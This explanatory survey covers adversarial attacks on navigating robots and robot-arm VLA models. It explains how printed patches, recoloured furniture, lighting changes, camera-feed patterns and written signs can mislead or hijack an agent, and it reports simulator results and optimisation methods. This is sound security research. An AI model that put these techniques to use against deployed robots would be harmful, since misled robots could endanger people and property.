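# Physical adversarial attacks on navigating robots, and how natural they look to people

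## How a robot's surroundings can be used to attack it

An adversarial attack changes a machine-learning model's input to make the model err or do what the attacker wants. Much of the research on these attacks concerns stored images, whose pixels the researcher can edit directly. If a robot navigates by camera, an attacker can also change the model's input without access to the robot's software, by putting a sticker on a television, repainting a chair, changing the lighting or hanging up a written sign. The camera records the change and passes it to the model. This is called a physical attack, whereas a digital attack edits the pixels or data that reach the model and requires access to the camera feed or the software.

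Both kinds threaten embodied agents, meaning AI systems that perceive and act through a real or simulated body. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records, up to August 2026, of attacks on robots driven by large pretrained models and on the systems around them. Half of the records involve corrupted sensor data. The survey rates the evidence from the physical world as weaker than that from digital tests.

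### From camera image to movement

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, took a light mobile robot into six homes for which it had no map and told it to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. Their most successful software works in separate stages, so it is easy to see where a changed scene gets in:

1. The camera records a colour image together with the distance to each visible point.
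2. An object detector, a neural network named Mask R-CNN, outlines the objects in the colour image and labels them.
3. The software uses the distances and the robot's position to transfer the labels onto a map seen from above, with cells of 5 by 5 cm. Each object category has its own layer, and a cell in that layer holds a one where the detector found such an object and a zero elsewhere.
4. A learned exploration module picks a promising part of the map to search. As soon as the layer for the target holds a single one, the robot stops exploring and makes the labelled cells its destination.
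5. A path planner works out a route and issues one move: 25 cm forward, a 30-degree turn, or stop. Then the camera records the next image.

A patterned sticker affects the second step, the detector. Everything after the detector works from its labels, so later steps don't correct a wrong one. If the pattern stops the detector from recognising a television, the television's layer stays empty and the robot drives past, searching until its time runs out. If a pattern on a cupboard makes the detector report a couch, the robot heads for the cupboard. A flat sticker should leave the measured distances almost unchanged, so the robot would still steer around the television it failed to recognise. The distance sensor is also a weak point, even without an attacker. Five of this software's six failures in the homes came from depth errors, which Gervet and colleagues attribute to sensor noise and reflections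 in mirrors and televisions.

Other robots keep no such map. In an end-to-end design, a single neural network turns sensor data and a goal into movements. A vision-language-action (VLA) model does the same with camera images and an instruction in words. In these robots, a changed surface can alter the robot's movement without producing a wrong label that an engineer could find afterwards.

Robots whose models can read text can also be attacked with written signs. Liu and colleagues distinguish these sharply from patches, which corrupt recognition. With a sign, the camera and the text recognition may work perfectly, but the robot wrongly treats words found in the scene as an order. Better vision would help against patches but not signs, which require rules about whose words the robot may obey.

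Whatever the design, the robot's movement determines its next image. A small error at one step changes the viewpoint, which can cause another error, and these errors can compound over a long route.

### Three tasks and two scores

Researchers test attacks on navigation tasks with fixed rules, and three of these tasks matter most here.

In object-goal navigation, the robot receives a category, such as "chair", and must find an instance of it in an unfamiliar building. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) counts an attempt as successful if the robot issues a stop command at a place it can physically occupy, within a set distance of the object (the paper suggests 1 m), and with the object in view or viewable from there. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) argued that without a stop command, a robot could get credit for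 reaching its goal by chance. The requirement also gives an attacker another way to make the robot fail, which is to keep it from stopping once it reaches the chair.

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the robot gets a route instruction instead of a category, for example "Leave the bedroom, pass the sofa and wait by the sink." *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 m from the goal as the usual threshold for success. The best agents now succeed more than 85% of the time in idealised simulation, but real robots do far worse, even without an attack.

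The third task, embodied question answering, comes from *Embodied Question Answering* (2017). The agent starts at a random spot, receives a question about something in the building, explores until it has the information and then answers. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) describes two measures of performance, which are how close the agent ends up to the object it was asked about and how often it answers correctly. An attack can therefore succeed by making the agent answer incorrectly, even if it navigates perfectly.

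For the other two tasks the basic score is the navigation success rate, the share of trials in which the agent reaches its instructed goal. Anderson and colleagues added success weighted by path length (SPL), which also takes account of detours:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S_i \min\left(1,\; \ell_i / p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of trials, $S_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest possible path, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took.

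Suppose a robot makes four trips, each with a shortest path of 10 m. It reaches the goal twice by the shortest path and once after 20 m, and it fails once. Its success rate is 75%, and its SPL (success weighted by path length) is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or about 0.63. Now suppose a sticker hides the target from a distance but not from close up, so all three successful trips take 20 m. The success rate is still 75%, but SPL drops to 1.5/4, or about 0.38.

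Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, put an adversarial patch, a bounded printed pattern that misleads a model, on a bed in a simulated home. The robot found the bed in 94% of trials both with and without the patch, but its SPL (success weighted by path length) fell from 0.56 to 0.46 with the patch, an effect that can't be seen from the success rate alone.

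Batra and colleagues list several weaknesses of SPL. A robot that travels 30 m and stops just outside the permitted distance from its goal scores zero, the same as a robot that never moved. SPL does not penalize turning on the spot, so the score would not reflect an attack that leaves a robot spinning before it sets off. Because each run counts as either a success or a failure, the score also varies a good deal between repeated runs, so a small drop over a few trials is weak evidence that an attack had an effect.

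Papers on attacks also report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its stated effect. That effect may be a single missed detection or a failed journey, and the success rates for the two can differ widely.

### The two attack problems

A digital attack on an image classifier starts from an image $x$, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier assigns a probability $P(y|x)$ to each label $y$. The attacker picks a wrong label $y_t$ and looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

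$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p < \varepsilon$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the attacker's change, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered pixels, $L_1$ adds up the sizes of all the alterations, and $L_\infty$ takes the largest single one. An attacker who can see inside the model calculates how each pixel affects the probability of the wrong label, changes all the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this while keeping the overall change within $\varepsilon$.

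A moving robot complicates matters, because the attacker does not know in advance which images the camera will record. Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Attack*, dealt with this by adding one fixed pattern $\delta$ to every frame:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

At time $t$ the robot is in situation $s_t$, but it chooses its action $a_t$ from the altered view $s_t+\delta$. $R$ is the reward for that action, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The attacker minimises the reward over the whole journey instead of the accuracy on each frame. The resulting calculation weights each frame according to how the journey is likely to go from there, instead of treating all frames alike as attacks on collections of unrelated photographs do.

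For a physical attack the unknown is a surface or an object. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method on which most later work builds, expectation over transformation. In their formula $x$ is the original colouring of an object and $x'$ the altered one:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

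Each $t$ (no longer a time) is one set of conditions under which the object might be photographed: a distance, an angle, a light level, some camera noise and some error in the printed colours. $T$ is the range of these conditions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $d$ measures the difference between photographs of the altered and the original object, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attacker.

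Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. It picks some conditions at random, renders the object under each, works out how the colouring should change to help in each case, applies the average of those changes, and repeats. For a fixed pose and lighting, every pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of the colours of points on the object's surface plus a constant, so $t(x) = Mx + b$, where $M$ holds the weights and $b$ the constants. The same weights determine which surface points to alter to change a given pixel. A differentiable renderer is software that draws a 3D scene and supplies this information.

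Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle coloured to make an image classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball coloured to make it label it an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. It labelled the turtle correctly in 2% and the baseball correctly in 10%, and gave other wrong labels in the rest.

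An attack that has to work in a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger change. In simulation, Athalye and colleagues' average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for 3D objects seen from all sides than for flat images under mild rotation and rescaling. The two tests used different materials, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it explains why physical attacks tend to be conspicuous. The method also does not guarantee that an attack will work in conditions outside the range the attacker included.

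Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to object-goal navigation, but their patch only had to make the detector miss the object, not give it a particular wrong label. With no patch, the detector missed a simulated television from 19% of the sampled viewpoints. A patch optimised from one viewpoint raised that to 74%, and a patch optimised from 20 viewpoints raised it to 89%.

A robot may still find an object that its detector misses from most viewpoints. When Chen and colleagues tuned the patch's transparency as well, the detector missed the television from 98% of viewpoints, yet the robot still found it in 60% of trials. One likely reason is that their navigation simulator cannot draw transparent materials, so the patch looked different there. Another may be that the robot has many chances to detect the television. Suppose a robot like the one in the six homes, which needs only a single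 detection, has a 2% chance of detecting the television each time it looks. Over 50 independent looks, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Successive camera frames resemble each other, so the true chance would be higher, but hiding an object from such a robot still requires success in nearly every view, whereas making it detect an object that isn't there may take only one.

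### What separates the two in practice

| | Digital attack | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | The camera feed or the software | The place where the robot works |
| What the attacker controls | Pixel values, possibly across the whole frame | A surface, object, sign or light, usually in part of the frame |
| Views the attack must fool | The frames that the attacker edits | Every distance and angle from which the robot may approach |
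| What weakens the change on its way to the model | Little, if the edit comes just before the model | Printing errors, lighting, obstruction, motion, automatic exposure, camera noise |
| Whether bystanders can see it | No, unless they watch the robot's video | Yes, as long as the change stays in place |

Attacks also differ, separately from these distinctions, in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker can use the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs or behaviour. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture. Physical attacks can be white-box too. Chen and colleagues designed one for physical use in which they calculated a patch from the detector's internals and then needed only to place it on the object. An attacker with a copy of the same detector could calculate the patch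 without touching the robot.

Some attacks are hard to classify as digital or physical. Ying and colleagues' method adds a fixed pattern to the camera's frames, and they suggest that a sticker on the robot's camera could produce the same pattern. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, list the method among physical attacks. Chen and colleagues object that attackers rarely control the camera. Their objection is persuasive, and since the method changes the frames themselves, it belongs with the digital attacks.

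Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about attacks that recolour whole objects. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) recoloured objects in simulation to attack question-answering agents, and proposed projection or 3D printing as ways to bring the attack into real rooms later. A sticker is surely cheaper than reprinting a whole object. But Chen and colleagues did not print their patch either, so while it is reasonable to expect the patch to be practical, they have not shown that it is.

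Many such expectations fail at the printing stage. Athalye and colleagues found that commercial 3D printing produced large colour errors, which varied from one print to the next. Because a correction table for the printer would not have been enough, they included random colour errors among the conditions in $T$.

### Natural, unnoticed or undetected

Because people can see a physical attack, they can also remove it. Papers therefore often describe their attacks as natural, imperceptible or stealthy, frequently as if the words were interchangeable. They refer to different things:

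- Naturalness is how far a scene looks to people like one that could occur without tampering.
- Imperceptibility is the failure of people to notice any change.
- Stealth towards automatic detectors is the failure of software to flag the attack.

A framed picture of a cat on a living-room wall is easy to see and looks natural. Most people may not notice a faint blotch on a white door, but those who do may find it odd. How people react to these objects doesn't determine what a detection program would do, and Wang, Hu and Mu describe a defence built specifically to find patches that look natural to people.

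Chen and colleagues made their patch partly transparent so that people would be less likely to see it. This is a step towards imperceptibility, but they reported it as greater naturalness. They supported the claim with side-by-side pictures and left tests of human perception to future work. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 whose authors called them natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 papers contained no experiment to support the claim.

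Research on digital attacks used a pixel bound, $\varepsilon$, in place of experiments with people, on the assumption that nobody would notice a small enough change. This assumption was doubtful even for flat images. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found pixel norms in 27 of 32 papers surveyed, half of which used them because earlier papers had, and advised against them after its own tests with people. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that closeness in such a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that shifting a photograph slightly is almost invisible but produces a large distance, while erasing a few important edges can change what people see but produces only a small one.

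The bound is also unclear in a physical scene, because it limits the difference between an altered image and an original, and a moving robot has no single original. Two frames of an untouched room, taken a step apart, can differ by far more than any usual $\varepsilon$. The size of the change also depends on where the camera is. A poster that covers 200 by 200 pixels from 1 m away covers about 50 by 50 from 4 m, so the number of altered pixels falls from 40,000 to 2,500 with no change to the poster. A person in the room sees the poster from their own position, not through the robot's camera. They see it alongside the furniture and judge it by what they expect to find on that wall.

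An attacker may also have no reason to keep the change small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) illustrates this with an attack that keeps an image's content recognisable but ignores the size of the change, and it gives the adversarial patch as a similar example. The turtle is another, because Athalye and colleagues required only that people could still identify the object, and they acknowledge that some of their alterations are noticeable. A written sign goes further, since it has to be legible to work.

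## Simulator experiments with full access to the robot's model

In most experiments with repainted objects and stickers, the attacker has a copy of the robot's neural network and a 3D model of the building, and the robot moves through a simulator instead of a real home. Such white-box experiments show how much harm a changed surface can do when its designer knows everything about the target, but they reveal less about the threat from an attacker without that knowledge. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025), a study of lighting attacks, criticises earlier work for assuming access to the model's internals, which a realistic attacker may not have.

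### How researchers calculate an adversarial surface

An object's texture is the image wrapped around its 3D shape, and it can hold hundreds of thousands of colour values. Random patterns usually do little damage, so researchers calculate how to change each value, as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle, except that the model now chooses movements instead of labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, set out the calculation as a loop:

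1. A differentiable renderer draws the scene as the robot's camera would see it from a chosen place.
2. The robot's model takes in this image, together with the instruction and its memory of earlier views, and assigns a probability to each possible action.
3. A formula called the loss measures how far these probabilities are from what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the robot to stop, the loss is low when the probability of stopping is high.
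4. The software works backwards from the loss through the model to the image's pixels, and from the pixels through the renderer to the object's surface. The result is the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight change in each surface colour.
5. The software shifts each colour a little in the direction that lowers the loss, keeps it within any limit on the size of the change, and starts again with other views and instructions.

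With $\theta$ for the texture, $I_i$ for the image from view $i$ and $L_i$ for the loss on that image, the gradient over $N$ views is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial I_i}\,\frac{\partial I_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor comes from the robot's model and the second from the renderer. Suppose a pixel in the front view takes 60% of its colour from one spot on a chair, and making that pixel 0.01 redder would lower the loss by 0.005, a rate of −0.5. The gradient for the spot is then (−0.5) × 0.6 = −0.3, so a redder spot helps the attacker. In a side view, the spot might supply only 20% of a pixel's colour, and extra red there might raise the loss at a rate of 0.9, giving a gradient of 0.9 × 0.2 = +0.18. The average of the two gradients is −0.06, so red still helps, but only slightly. Views often conflict like this, and the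 attacker has to use the same surface for every view.

Ordinary robot simulators can't supply the second factor, because they draw an image without keeping track of how each surface colour affected it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, and Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, all get round this in the same way. The simulator draws the room, a differentiable renderer draws only the object under attack, and the software pastes the object into the picture:

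$$I = m \odot I_{\text{object}}(\theta) + (1-m) \odot I_{\text{room}}$$

Here $m$ is 1 for pixels that show the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

If the pasted object looks different from the simulator's own version, the calculation may exploit quirks of the renderer that the robot will never encounter. *Tex3D* checked for this with unaltered objects and found that combining the two renderers raised the robot's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. The altered textures made the robot fail in 88.1% of trials when the renderers matched, 76.8% without matched lighting, and 65.8% without matched positions and camera views. *UNDREAM* (2025) notes that patches designed outside a simulator can also fail inside it because they look different there. To avoid this, it converts whole scenes from Unreal Engine, a program for photorealistic 3D graphics,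 into a form that supplies gradients.

### Choosing which objects to recolour

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* started this line of research in 2020. Its main target was PACMAN, an agent for embodied question answering in synthetic houses. When asked "What room is the chessboard located in?", the agent can use a nearby sofa and laptop to work out the room. Recolouring those two objects was enough to make its answer wrong, even with the chessboard left unchanged.

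To find such objects, the researchers took the agent's most recent views and calculated how strongly the probability of the correct answer depended on the features the network had extracted from each one. They kept the three most influential views and recoloured the objects visible in them, usually no more than five or six. They gave more influential views more weight when calculating the new colours. No pixel value in the rendered frames could change by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255.

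The table gives PACMAN's accuracy, which fell as it started farther from the object in question.

| Steps from start to object | No attack | Two earlier methods for static scenes | Influential views and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.2% | 16.1–17.2% | 6.2% |
| 30 | 44.2% | 15.3–16.4% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 39.9% | 13.1–14.3% | 3.4% |

The earlier methods, which ignore the agent's history of views, reduced the number of correct answers by about two thirds. Choosing the views and objects eliminated most of the remaining correct answers. A different agent, which starts near a partly hidden object and moves around to identify it, fell from 89.91% to 18.32% accuracy.

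The surroundings mattered most for questions about where an object was or what was on it. With one recoloured object, accuracy on these questions was 28.51%, and with several it was 4.67%. For questions about an object's colour the gap was smaller, 9.88% against 3.56%, presumably because the agent looks mainly at the object itself. (The paper introduces these four figures as attack success rates, but its argument only makes sense if they are the agent's remaining accuracy.)

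The researchers also designed textures to make the agent stop too early. Agents that started 50 steps away made almost no progress and finished about 46% farther from the object than they did in an unaltered house. The final distance hardly changed for agents that started 10 steps away, because they had little ground to cover.

An attacker would not need to know the exact question or route. In a test with 99 questions in five houses, accuracy from the nearest starting points was 51% without an attack and 6% with one. Accuracy under attack rose only to 10% when the researchers asked a different question about the same object, and to 8% when they moved the starting point. The recoloured objects lost more of their effect when the simulator's original renderer drew them, which the researchers attribute partly to compression of the saved textures and small differences in rendering. A real camera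 would presumably add larger differences.

As a defence, the researchers trained a new agent on a mix of clean and attacked scenes. Under attack, it answered 23.56% of questions correctly, compared with 5.67% for an ordinary agent and 8.49% for one trained with random noise on the objects.

The study also tested whether people could recognise the altered objects, but not whether the objects looked natural to them. Online workers saw 30 objects, each in a recoloured and a misshapen version, and chose what each one was from a short list. They identified 83.3% of the recoloured objects but only 32.7% of the misshapen ones. The agent, by contrast, did worse with the recoloured objects. Its accuracy from 30 steps away fell to 4.26% with altered textures and to 27.14% with altered shapes.

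### Sending an agent to the wrong place

Yang and colleagues tried to control an agent's whole route by recolouring a piece of furniture, rather than cause a single mistake such as a wrong answer or an early stop. They attacked HAMT, a 2021 VLN agent that chooses each move from its instruction, the current panorama and its memory of earlier ones. It moves between fixed viewpoints in 3D scans of 90 real indoor environments, which are more realistic than PACMAN's synthetic houses.

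For each attack, the software picked an object close to the agent's route and a destination at least 3 m from the instructed one. After passing the object, the agent was supposed to follow the attacker's route, whatever its instruction. The loss was

$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln \pi(\hat v_t \mid \text{instruction, route so far, views so far})$$

where $\hat v_t$ is the move the attacker wants at step $t$ and $\pi$ is the probability that the agent gives it. The loss reaches zero only if the agent gives every move on the attacker's route, including the final stop, a probability of 1. Later moves are harder to control, because the object may have gone out of sight.

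Yang and colleagues optimised each object on several routes that passed it, then tested it with a route and an instruction that neither the attack nor the agent had used before. Both had already used the building. In each test, they led the agent along the correct route as far as the object, then let it choose its own moves. The results therefore apply to trips on which the robot reaches the object, in a building whose 3D model the attacker has.

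The experiments used two collections of instructions. R2R has fairly short routes, and RxR has longer ones with more detailed instructions in several languages. The attacks on whole routes had 273 test cases from R2R and 254 from RxR. The first row of the table comes from a separate version of the attack, which was designed only to make the agent stop beside the object.

| Outcome | R2R, unaltered | R2R, attacked | RxR, unaltered | RxR, attacked |
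|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once beside the object | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Reaches the attacker's destination at any point | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Ends at the instructed destination | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

The stopping attack was by far the most reliable on R2R, probably because it needs only one decision, made when the object is close. Yang and colleagues suggest that it could create zones that robots can't cross. The attack was much weaker on RxR, which they attribute to that collection's longer routes teaching the agent to expect more steps before stopping. The third row fits their explanation, since the attacked agent passed through the attacker's destination in 79% of RxR trips but usually kept going.

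Yet the attack disrupted RxR agents at least as much, cutting their success rate by 33 percentage points, compared with 29 for R2R agents. The shares of trips that ended at each destination imply that at least 54% of attacked RxR trips and at least 25% of attacked R2R trips ended at neither the correct destination nor the attacker's. In many cases, the recoloured object made the agent get lost without letting the attacker control where it went.

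The unaltered scenes were rendered too, so the renderer does not explain these differences. Rendering alone did lower HAMT's success rate. Across all R2R test episodes in familiar buildings, the rate fell from 75.61% with the original photographs to 69.64% with rendered images. For RxR, it fell from 59.37% to 53.00%.

Yang and colleagues varied the attack on a smaller set of 147 R2R cases to see what made it work. Rendering takes a lot of memory, so in the main experiments they rendered only three viewpoints during optimisation, the one beside the object and the next two. With all three, 19.05% of trips ended at the attacker's destination. This fell to 12.25% with two viewpoints and 4.08% with one, which is barely above the rate for unaltered scenes in the full set, so optimising an object for a single viewpoint gives almost no control over the route. Using one instruction per route instead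 of three lowered the success rate to 12.93%, while doubling the optimisation time raised it to 26.53%. The main results therefore probably understate what an attacker with more time could do.

The limit on colour changes mattered less. In the main experiments, each colour value could shift by up to 30% of its full range. A limit of 10% reduced arrivals from 19.05% to 16.33%, and a limit of 50% raised them to 22.45%. These differences amount to only four or five trips, so they are weak evidence of how much a fainter change weakens the attack.

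Larger objects made the attack more effective. Yang and colleagues scored how closely the agent's path matched the attacker's, with a maximum of 100. The score rose by 0.59 for each additional percentage point of the camera image that the object filled at the attack viewpoint, so an object that filled 30% of the image instead of 10% would add about 12 points. Averaged over the views along the attacker's route, the gain was 1.50 points per percentage point. Sofas and tables were especially effective, which the researchers attributed at least partly to their size. Whether the instruction mentioned the object made no significant difference. They tested no small objects, since each had to fill at least 40% of one of the 36 pictures that make up a panorama. They also leave open whether the attack would work in the real world.

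### Hiding the destination behind a patch

Chen and colleagues attached a patch to the object the robot was looking for, rather than repainting furniture. Their robot, PEANUT (2023), builds a map of the home and uses a Mask R-CNN detector to find objects, like the robot in the six real homes. This simplified the calculation, because the gradient had to pass only through the detector, not the navigation software. They chose the views by placing simulated cameras in circles around the object and keeping those from which the detector confidently recognised it without a patch.

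The researchers first optimised the patch's colours at a fixed opacity. They then kept the colours and optimised the opacity of each point, because adjusting both at once could pull the calculation in conflicting directions. The opacity stage was meant to make the patch less visible to people, but it used the same loss as the colour stage, which measures only how badly the detector performs, not how visible the patch is. The opacity stage also made the attack stronger.

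In a simpler experiment, a patch with optimised colours and uniform opacity hid the television from fewer viewpoints as it became more transparent. It hid the television from 90.91% of viewpoints at 60% opacity, 71.90% at 40% and 22.31% at 20%, barely above the 19% with no patch. Chen and colleagues describe the patch as nearly invisible at 20% opacity. Their only evidence of how visible or natural a patch looks is again pictures.

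For each object, the table shows how often the robot found it and the robot's SPL, which also accounts for detours. The middle column gives results for an attack that recolours the whole object, using the method from *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*.

| Object | Success, no attack | Success, whole object recoloured | Success, patch | SPL, no attack | SPL, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
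| Television | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Plant | 93.75% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 94.11% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Chair | 100% | 100% | 83.33% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Sofa | 100% | 100% | 78.57% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Toilet | 81.25% | 75% | 56.25% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Average | 94.85% | 84.44% | 72.46% | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The success rate fell by 22 percentage points on average, but the fall ranged from 40 points for the television to none for the bed. A bed is large, so much of it stays visible around a patch, which may be why the robot still found it. The comparison between objects is weak, though, because Chen and colleagues tested each category in a single home, and the home may matter as much as the object. They also describe 100 trips per category, which would give whole-number percentages, but they report figures such as 93.75% and 78.57%, which fit 15 of 16 trips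 and 11 of 14. If the trip counts were that small, the patch made the robot miss the toilet on four more trips out of 16, and a few chance results could change the ranking.

The detector missed the patched television from 98.35% of viewpoints, which leaves a 1.65% chance of detection per look. If one detection is enough, the robot's 60% success rate is what 55 independent looks would give:

$$1 - 0.9835^{55} \approx 0.60$$

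The result for the recoloured television fits the same account. Recolouring hid it from 85.12% of viewpoints, but the robot still found it every time. The formula predicts that a robot with 55 independent looks would find it on more than 99.9% of trips. Hiding the television from the last few viewpoints therefore matters more to an attacker than hiding it from all the others.

The number 55 fits the result but does not come from a record of the robot's trips. Real frames are not independent. Only the detector test showed the patch's transparency. The 98.35% figure cannot be a share of the 100 unseen viewpoints that Chen and colleagues describe. It fits 119 out of 121, so it may include viewpoints that they used to design the patch.

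In these tests a flat patch did better than a recoloured object, but the two were made with different methods. Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same method to optimise a textured bottle and the flat top of a thin block. They attacked a robot arm with a camera on its wrist, which sees objects from changing angles much as a moving robot does. When the camera viewed the objects almost straight on, the arm went to the flat pattern in 73% of trials and to the bottle in 78%. At the most oblique angles the rates were 10.6% and 34.2%. The flat pattern did worse there because it looks very narrow from the side.

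Lee and colleagues also found that attacks work better when they draw the robot closer. Textures that steered the arm towards the bottle made it miss its goal in 82% of trials, compared with 15% for textures that only disrupted its movements. A disrupted arm soon turned its camera away from the bottle and recovered. A navigating robot that drives past a recoloured chair could recover in the same way.

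### The same kind of attack on the camera feed

A digital attack avoids these problems of angle and visibility. Ying and colleagues tested their fixed pattern on agents that travelled to given coordinates in simulated buildings. In buildings from the Gibson collection, an agent with a colour camera succeeded on 83% of trips without the pattern and on 1% to 2% with it. A standard method from image classification, which treats the frames as unrelated pictures, cut success to 5%.

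Taking account of the whole journey mattered more for an agent that received only distance images. The standard method cut its success rate from 92% to 44%, while the two methods Ying and colleagues designed cut it to between 5% and 9%. One of these needs no information about the agent's progress except whether it arrived. It gives the most weight to decisions near the end of successful trips and changes the pattern to make those decisions less likely. The researchers needed only five trips to calculate a pattern.

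These drops are much larger than those from patches and furniture, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, because an agent that travels to coordinates has no object to recognise. Still, a pattern in the camera feed has advantages for the attacker. It fills every frame, so it never goes out of view or changes size, and it can also alter distance readings.

### What newer robots change

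PACMAN, HAMT and PEANUT predate the current generation of robot models. The closest tests on newer models involve VLA models that control robot arms. These tests show whether optimised textures still work, but not whether they can send a robot to the wrong room. *Tex3D* tested four such models on simulated tabletop tasks. Textures designed only to cause failure raised the failure rate of OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, from 24.1% to 88.1%. They raised the rate for π0.5, a more capable model from 2025, from 2.8% to 69.3%. Random noise on the object raised the two rates only to 31.1% and 7.4%.

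The study also revived the idea of concentrating on influential views, giving more weight to frames in which the scene changes quickly, such as when the gripper closes on an object. With this weighting, OpenVLA's failure rate was 88.1%, compared with 82.1% when all frames counted equally.

Dai and colleagues set a harder test by using one texture for ten different tasks. They recoloured a plate or a bowl to steer the arm upwards whatever its instruction. Across two models, two sets of tasks and both objects, average success fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. An attacker can therefore disrupt a versatile model without predicting its next task. The effect depended heavily on the direction of steering. In one set of tasks, a plate designed to steer π0.5 upwards cut its success to 33%, while one designed to steer it downwards left it at 91%, probably because the arm has to move down to grasp things anyway.

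Their results also suggest that newer models are less affected by surfaces that merely look strange. A bowl covered in random noise reduced OpenVLA's success from 77% to 53% in one set of tasks, but π0.5's only from 99% to 98%. Part of the adversarial textures' effect on OpenVLA may therefore come from its general sensitivity to unfamiliar surfaces. This may also explain why textures designed for π0.5 reduced OpenVLA's success to between 26% and 61%, while π0.5 still succeeded in 92% to 97% of trials with textures designed for OpenVLA.

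*Tex3D* reports more success in that second direction. Its OpenVLA textures made π0.5 fail in 28% to 37% of trials, compared with 1% to 6% without an attack. The difference may come from the textures' design. Dai and colleagues' textures had to work across ten tasks and push in a set direction, whereas *Tex3D* optimises a texture for one task and restricts it to smooth colour changes, partly to help it work on other models.

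Whether a texture also works on other models matters more as navigation agents change. MapGPT, for example, uses a large language model to choose its moves. If a company keeps such a model on its own servers, an outsider can't calculate a gradient through it. The attacker can optimise a texture on a public model and hope it also works on the private one, or can search by trial and error. *AdvNav* (2026) used trial and error to attack both HAMT and MapGPT with access only to the agents' inputs and outputs.

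## Simulator experiments that observe only the robot's behaviour

An attacker who can't calculate a gradient can search by trial and error. The attacker makes a change, watches where the robot goes, keeps the change if it disrupted the trip more than the last one did, and varies it again. Each try takes a whole trip and returns only a score or two, so the method works best when there is little to adjust, such as the brightness of a lamp, which is a single number, rather than an object's texture.

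*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* used this method to find harmful lighting, and *AdvNav* used it to find harmful haze in the camera image. Both define the attack success rate as the share of normally successful trips that fail under attack.

### Searching for a harmful brightness

The lighting attack targeted two agents. The *SPOC* (2023) agent learned to navigate by imitating shortest paths through simulated houses, and *FLaRe* (2024) improved that agent with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Both use colour cameras and no distance sensor. They attempted 200 trips in ObjectNav (object-goal navigation), 200 in Fetch (find an object and pick it up) and 172 in RoomVisit (visit every room). The researchers call these VLN tasks, although none of the instructions describes a route.

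The search treats every trip separately:

1. The simulator runs the trip in normal light. If the agent fails, there is nothing to attack.
2. It runs the same trip twice more, once slightly brighter and once slightly darker, and the search ends if either run fails.
3. If both succeed, the software scores the two paths and moves the brightness towards the more harmful setting. Occasionally it moves the other way on purpose, to avoid getting stuck.
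4. The process repeats until a run fails or the permitted rounds run out.

The score adds up the agent's distance from its goal, $d_t$, over all $T$ steps of the path, and gives later steps more weight:

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T}\, d_t$$

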